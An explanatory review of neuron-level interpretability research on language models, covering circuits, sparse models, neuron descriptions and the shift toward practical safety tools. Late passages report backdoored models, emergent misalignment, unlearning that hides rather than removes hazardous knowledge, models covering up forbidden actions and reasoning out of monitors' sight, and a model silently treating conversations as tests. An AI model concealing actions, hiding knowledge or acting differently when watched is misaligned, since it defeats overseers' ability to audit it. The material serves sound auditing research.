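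But if the researcher records only whether the output is above zero, as one might record only a classifier's answer, both explanations predict "yes". They also agree for every other combination of values that h1 and h2 can take, so no swap can distinguish them unless the researcher measures the output more precisely.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same problem in trained networks. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, computed XOR perfectly. It was small enough that they could list every circuit (any part of the network connecting inputs to the output) and test every reading of its units as logic gates. Many circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own, and a single circuit could have several valid readings. They also tested two candidate algorithms by swapping activations between inputs. Both algorithms matched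 the network perfectly, each in more than one place in the network.

Redundant units cause a similar difficulty. Suppose two units, A and B, each copy an input x that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses this example to show why preferring simple explanations doesn't always help. A alone reproduces the output, and so does B alone, and the two explanations are equally simple. Setting A to 1 while x is 0 changes the output to 1, which the explanation that uses only B can't predict. The same test on B rules out the explanation that uses only A. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which intervention will distinguish the candidate explanations.

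More broadly, the paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the result of a survey. Researchers should state which questions the explanation has to answer, what forms it may take and how they measure its errors. They should then report how uncertain it is, along with any other explanations that fit equally well. The paper exempts exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses without testing them.

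Méloux and colleagues point out that one could accept any explanation that helps predict or control the network's behaviour. By that standard, either account of the XOR network will do, as long as nobody relies on it for an intervention where the two predict different results. The claim that a unit *represents* a count is stronger, and needs evidence that rules out the alternative.

### A language model with known parts

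The XOR networks are a long way from language. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories and designed it to be easier to check. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, but at each token only the eight largest activations keep their values and the rest become zero:

MLP(x) = V · Top8(ReLU(W · x))

The output is therefore a sum of eight neurons' output vectors, each multiplied by that neuron's activation, and the researchers know which eight. SAEs are based on the assumption that activations are sums of this kind, so the researchers could compare the features the SAE learned with the real neurons.

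The neurons' meanings are less certain, because nobody chose them in advance. In a test of interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons from the excerpts that activated them most, then judged which of 20 new excerpts activated each one. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 66.7% for an ordinary model with as many neurons. Guessing would score 50%. Like similar tests, this one penalizes overly broad descriptions too little.

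Korznikov and colleagues then compared an SAE with a transcoder, a similar network that predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input rather than from the output itself. Both had 8,192 features, with eight active at a time. For each real neuron in the middle layer, they found the learned feature with the most similar output vector, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

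| | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Relative squared error in the output | 0.038 | 0.010 |
| Average similarity to the real output vectors | 0.465 | 0.709 |

The SAE's similarity is less impressive than it looks, because the best match among 8,192 random vectors of 256 numbers each would already average about 0.24. So the SAE rebuilt the output fairly accurately from features that mostly weren't the real ones. Heap and colleagues had also planted features in simpler artificial data, and SAEs recovered those almost perfectly when they had enough features and a suitable sparsity penalty.

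The transcoder may have an unfair advantage because it has almost the same form as the MLP block. To check, Korznikov and colleagues allowed four or 16 active features instead of eight and tried two other ways of limiting activity. The transcoder still did better every time, but it also had the advantage of receiving the same input as the real neurons. An SAE has to identify from 256 numbers which eight of 8,192 vectors produced them, and its single layer might fail to do this even if it had learned the right vectors.

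### Copying the sparse layer into a dense one

Korznikov and colleagues also used the model to study how polysemantic neurons arise. They trained an ordinary MLP to reproduce the middle layer's outputs with an eighth as many neurons (1,024) and no limit on how many could be active. To match the two sets of neurons, they averaged the copy's activations over the inputs on which a given sparse neuron was active, and did the reverse.

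Each sparse neuron was linked mainly to about 20 neurons in the copy, which together had 80% of the total activation. Each neuron in the copy was linked in the same way to about 150 sparse neurons. One neuron in the copy combined sparse neurons that fire on "own", "they", "together" and "upon" and make quite different words more likely to follow.

The figure of 150 probably overstates the mixing. Eight sparse neurons are active on each input, so even if a neuron in the copy followed only one of them, the averages would also link it to the other seven, which vary from input to input. The same flaw could explain why sparse neurons that are often active together have overlapping links to the copy, since their averages cover many of the same inputs. The overlap therefore may not contradict the toy model of superposition, which predicts sharing between features that rarely occur together.

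The weights provide some independent evidence that the links reflect how the copy works, even if the count is too high. Each copied neuron's weights resembled a weighted average of its linked sparse neurons' weights, with a similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 when the links were shuffled.

It is doubtful that this result applies to networks trained in the usual way. The copy had to reproduce the combined effect of 8,192 neurons with only 1,024, so its training favored mixing them. A network that learns directly from text has no such target, so it can ignore rare features or merge related ones, as Cammarata believes networks do. Because the experiment builds in the compression, it can't test whether superposition happens in ordinary training.

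The ordinary model that scored 60.5% is more relevant here, because it also has 1,024 neurons per layer and learned from the stories themselves. Its neurons were hard to describe, perhaps because they respond to unrelated things or because they do something too broad for a short description to capture. Korznikov and colleagues could run this model and the sparse one on the same stories and match neurons between the two, as they did for the copy, preferably with a measure that allows for sparse neurons being active together.

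## Can today's language models be read neuron by neuron?

Reading a language model neuron by neuron requires a short list of the neurons that matter for an output and a correct description of each. In the ordinary model trained on children's stories, descriptions predicted the neurons' activations only somewhat better than guessing. Since late 2025, several research groups have reported better results on much larger models.

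### A few hundred neurons for one grammatical choice

The first of these results, which Transluce released in November 2025, comes from the study in which Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from SAEs. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the beginnings of sentences and compared its scores for two forms of the next verb. After "The parents", for example, "are" should score higher than "is". In harder sentences, another noun comes between the subject and its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which should be followed by "does" rather than "do".

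They looked for a circuit, meaning a small set of neurons that accounts for this preference. (A neuron counts separately at each position in the sentence.) To test a circuit, they set every neuron outside it to its mean activation and measured how much of the preference was left:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m intact − m with no neurons)

Here m is the correct verb's score minus the wrong verb's, and "no neurons" means that every neuron is at its mean. They then ablated only the circuit and used the same formula to calculate a second score, which they call completeness. This is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients. It should be close to 0, and a high score would indicate redundancy, meaning that other neurons can produce the same preference without the circuit. Suppose m is 4 in the intact model, 0 with no neurons, 3.6 with only the circuit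 and 0.2 without the circuit. Then faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.05.

To choose the neurons, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether a noun is singular or plural. They scored each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two sentences by the slope of m with respect to that activation. They kept the neurons with the highest scores and tested them on 40 new pairs.

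The slopes came from RelP (relevance patching), which replaces the network's curved steps with straight lines during the backward pass. A gated neuron shows how this works. If g is the gate's weighted sum, u is the plain sum and σ is the sigmoid, then

a = g · σ(g) · u

With g = 2 and u = 3, σ(g) is 0.88 and the activation is 5.28. RelP treats the 0.88 as a constant, so the slope for g is 0.88 × 3 = 2.64, and multiplying it by g gives 5.28. The same calculation for u also gives 5.28, so g and u together get credit for twice the activation. RelP halves both amounts so they add up to 5.28. RelP takes one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients took ten in this study and mostly found worse circuits.

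RelP also freezes the attention pattern, so its scores leave out any effect a neuron has by changing where the model attends. This may lead to a poor choice of neurons, but it can't distort the tests of the chosen circuit, because those tests run on the original model.

In a model with 458,752 neurons, circuits of about 200 neurons had near-perfect scores on both tests, and about 100 were enough to control the verb. SAE circuits had to be about as large. Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because researchers compared them with an MLP block's outputs to the residual stream rather than with its neurons' activations. Circuits built from those outputs had to be about 100 times larger, which fits the mathematical argument that the stream's individual coordinates have no special role.

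The result shows that few neurons matter for this choice, but not that anyone can read them, because the test doesn't use descriptions of the neurons. The attention layers also kept working throughout the test. Even starting from only the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections between them to reach a faithfulness of 80%.

### From Dallas to Austin

The second task Arora and colleagues studied has an intermediate step. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model might first work out that the state is Texas. Anthropic researchers had found such a step in another model, using learned features instead of neurons. Arora and colleagues looked for it in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B with 50 such questions. They had no second prompt for comparison, so they multiplied each neuron's whole activation by its slope. They kept the neurons that accounted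 for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens.

For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful automated descriptions, taken from the work by Choi and colleagues, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Then they multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the groups, this changed the model's answer in a way that fits the label. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing the "state" group left the top answer the same.

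They also tested one "say a capital" neuron on all 50 questions. According to its description, it fires on the word "is" in statements about state capitals. They could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", in most questions by scaling the neuron's activation between 0 and 2 times its normal value.

These interventions are good evidence for the labels, since suppressing neurons unrelated to Texas would be unlikely to make the model name other states' capitals. But Arora and colleagues knew what to look for when selecting neurons, because they took their six categories from the earlier research. Someone who didn't already suspect that the route ran through Texas would have 257 descriptions to read and no obvious reason to ignore 234 of them. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for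 a person to interpret easily.

### How many neurons does ordinary text need?

Tigges and colleagues measured how many neurons a model needs to predict text in general. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP blocks consists of many smaller blocks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. In one layer, the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. They kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by only 2.9%.

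If the loss is 2.0, a rise of 2.9% is 0.058, so the model typically gives the correct next token about 6% less probability. This is an average, and the same 0.058 could come from a rise of 5.8 on one token in 100 and no change on the rest. On that one token, a probability of 0.5 would fall to 0.0015. Tigges and colleagues describe the overall effect on the model's capabilities as modest.

The 92.2% also leaves out the shared expert in each layer, which works on every token and kept all its activations. In the reply, inneratom-ai includes the shared expert and finds that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under this rule, instead of 7.8%. (This fits a shared expert with 512 neurons, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is 18%.) When all the active neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough for the same loss. By any of these counts, the model can do without most of its activations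 on a given token.

To look for a trend, inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The test fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed. In the four families of dense models, which have no router, the results were:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
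| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number needed still rises about 20-fold.

For reading a model, the number of neurons matters more than their share of the total. Reading 286,000 neurons at ten seconds each would take 33 days for a single token. The comparison may exaggerate the growth in this number, because a larger model usually has a lower loss, which makes a limit of 2.9% of the loss stricter. Keeping the strongest activations is also a crude way to choose neurons, since Dhamdhere and colleagues found that a unit's activation can be a poor guide to its effect on the output. Choosing by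 attribution would probably preserve the predictions with fewer neurons.

The verb circuit was so much smaller mainly because its 200 neurons account only for a choice between two forms of one word, while a low loss requires preserving the model's probabilities for every possible next word. So a person can realistically study the neurons behind one narrow contrast, but not all the neurons behind even one prediction.

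The neurons in experts may also be less selective than they look. Their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends it. If the router sent one expert mostly numbers, many of its neurons would look like number neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the selectivity in those models comes from sorting the tokens. This may not apply to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, because the choice of expert there depends much less on which token it is, but inneratom-ai has not yet checked.

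### Does each neuron have one job?

A small number of active neurons helps a reader only if a person can describe each one's role. Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's role by its circuits. They trace which earlier neurons drive its activation and which later ones its output affects, then group cases with similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons have either one mode or one that matters far more than the others. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

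The number of modes a neuron has depends on how the method weighs its inputs against its outputs. For example, the neuron that makes "John" more likely has inputs that are unrelated to each other but a single output.

The findings mostly concern strong activations, meaning positive ones above the 97th percentile and negative ones below the 3rd. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their effect in these ranges. Oikarinen and Weng found a much less concentrated pattern in an image classifier, where the top 2% of images accounted for only 10% of a unit's effect, though the two studies measured effects differently.

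Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, based on what he calls preliminary audits of a related model, Qwen3-32B. Another 7% had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. In the 2023 study of GPT-2 XL, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. The two figures don't show how much more readable neurons have become, because the model, the tools and the criterion all changed.

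Cammarata's Titanic neuron shows how the choice of threshold affects the 90%. Suppose its highest activation is 10, every activation above 5 is about the Titanic, and those between 2 and 5 include the other voyages and steam engines. A researcher who counts only activations above half the maximum will find only the Titanic, while one who counts the strongest 1% will also find the other subjects if that group reaches down to 2. Cammarata prefers not to apply the same rule to every neuron.

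Sometimes a neuron's activations look unrelated because of a limitation in the tool. Cammarata found that the Titanic neuron's "unrelated" activations often came just before the word "boat". His tool had missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. In small samples he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations. That is a looser standard, since a neuron with five related functions would also meet it. Both figures depend on his team's judgement of what is related, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90%.

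Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic avoid part of this difficulty by looking at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If so, a reader doesn't need a separate interpretation of an output for every layer.

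To find out what an output vector means, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities, and this one shows how sensitive later activations are to earlier ones. The lens averages these tables over many positions in a text to produce one fixed table for each layer (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). Applying the table to a vector yields a list of tokens that suggest its meaning. But some positions have very noisy gradients that corrupt the average. Averaging can also hide an effect that changes direction, as it did in the XOR network, where the mean slope was 0. The J-lens could therefore miss a neuron's second effect, in which case the 1% figure would be too low.

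Even if the 1% figure is correct, neurons may still respond to more than one thing. The "John" neuron adds one concept, but someone who sees it fire can't tell which John the text is about. The finding is most useful for questions about what the model will write next.

The same study helps to explain why Huang and colleagues could not change GPT-2 XL's answers as expected by swapping a single neuron's activation. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore depend on many neurons even if a person can describe what most of them represent.

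### What the new descriptions predict

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write a description of each one. A judge model given a description distinguished passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

Random text is an easy comparison because a description that is too broad can still do well. For a neuron that fires on passages about Colorado, "US states" would separate those passages from random text nearly as well as "Colorado" would, but it would wrongly include passages about Utah. How rarely the neuron fires also matters, as it did for the lion unit. If the neuron fires in one passage in 100, and the judge misclassifies 5% of the passages that activate it and 5% of those that don't, only 16% of the passages the judge picks out will activate the neuron.

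A harder test replaced the neuron's activations with ones a model predicted from the description, token by token. Like the ablation score in the GPT-2 study, this measures how much of the damage from ablating a neuron the predicted activations undo. They undid 73% of the maximum that could be restored, rather than 73% of all the damage. In a hypothetical case where ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.006 of that can be restored, recovering 73% of the maximum reduces the loss by 0.0044, or 44% of the total damage. The result also covers only strong activations, so it doesn't show that the descriptions capture a neuron's weaker ones.

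A model given the descriptions could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions therefore identify something that drives the neurons, but they may be incomplete, since a neuron might also respond to a second kind of input that the text doesn't include.

### Groups that recur across texts

Most of these studies start with a neuron or task that a person chose. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead searched for groups of neurons that work together, without deciding beforehand what the groups should do. They ran ten million prompts through Llama 3.1 8B and used gradient times activation to find the five neurons in each layer with the most influence on the most likely next token. They linked neurons that appeared on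 this list together much more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then used an algorithm to divide the linked neurons into groups.

One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. For the prompt "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential". Setting the six neurons to zero changes the prediction to "crucial".

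Shilov and colleagues measured such changes with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Over prompts that end in "an", removing the group gave a median divergence of 4.99. They then removed nearly all the other neurons in the same six layers, which have 86,016 neurons in total, but kept the group and four neurons that are influential on a large share of all prompts. The median divergence was then only 0.053.

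Testing the six neurons one at a time would have missed all this. On prompts where the whole group worked, removing any single member left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, about the same as removing none. One neuron in layer 14 could perform most of the group's function alone, but two others could largely replace it. Groups vary in how redundant they are. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

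Shilov and colleagues counted a prompt as explained if removing a group of neurons clearly changed the prediction and keeping only that group in at least one layer preserved it. On new prompts, groups of up to 128 neurons met this standard 10.3% of the time, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Only 3.3% of prompts had a group that worked for at least 12 of the model's 32 layers at once. Even for those prompts, the explanation does not cover the attention layers or the remaining MLP layers.

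A language model sorted the groups by function, putting 42.3% under common phrases, 19.5% under suppression of particular tokens, and 3.7% under retrieval and computation combined. Shilov and colleagues warn that these labels may be wrong or too broad, and that the search may have missed many groups. For example, the search covered only the last position in each prompt, so it couldn't find neurons that work together across several words.

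### From readable neurons to complex behaviour

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum post (testingthewaters, 2026), objects to Goodfire's work on the grounds that choosing a vowel after "an" is far from the behaviour that worries people about AI systems. People want to understand models partly to anticipate problems in situations nobody has tested, so the choice of test text matters a great deal. The post calls for results on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, on gibberish, and on malicious prompts. It also proposes testing whether an explanation of the model's behaviour tells the user more than reading the prompt would.

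That is a good test because many of the neurons described so far would fail it. Anyone can see that a prompt mentions Colorado. A neuron description is valuable when it reveals something the text doesn't, such as an intermediate step in the model's computation or a behaviour a developer didn't know about.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) made the closest attempt in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They selected neurons using the examples that activated them most strongly, automated descriptions and J-lens readings, then tested them on practical tasks. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The neurons need no labelled examples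 or extra training, so they are useful when nobody has collected examples of the behaviour.

To audit models that had received extra training, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. The altered models had known problems. Some had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in general, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. The extra training had mostly reused the neurons' existing functions, which may be why descriptions of the original neurons were still informative.

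They also examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through a mechanism that resembles a backdoor. The evidence for this came from the models' neurons. A low score on a cybersecurity test would not show whether the knowledge was hidden or removed.

This is the strongest reply to the objection, but it has limits. The comparison requires the original model, which a company has but an outside auditor may not. Somebody had also altered each model on purpose, so there was something definite to find. An auditor of an ordinary new model doesn't know whether it has a hidden behaviour, or how large a change in a neuron should cause concern.

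Knowing what every neuron does would also not tell us how the neurons interact. Turner and colleagues, who still describe neurons as polysemantic, report that many of the weights between learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. A large weight between two well-described neurons may likewise be irrelevant to what the model does.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term goal of breaking models down into interpretable parts and describing how those parts interact. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

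Lindsey gives practical reasons for examining a model's internal activity. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss some of it. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Researchers have found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but they have had more success translating its internal activity into text.

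*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such translator, the natural language autoencoder, which is built from two copies of a language model. One turns a vector from the residual stream into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from that description. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented a conversation as a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Such checks are necessary because training rewards the descriptions for allowing an accurate reconstruction, not directly for being true.

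Lindsey's reasons for the change of priorities mostly concern how soon the work will be useful, and the change isn't evidence that neurons are unreadable. Translators describe the combined effect of many neurons in a sentence or two, which suits an urgent investigation. Neurons are parts of the model, so a researcher can ablate one and check whether its description holds. An investigator could use a translator to get a hypothesis about a model's behaviour, then test it on the neurons that produce that behaviour.
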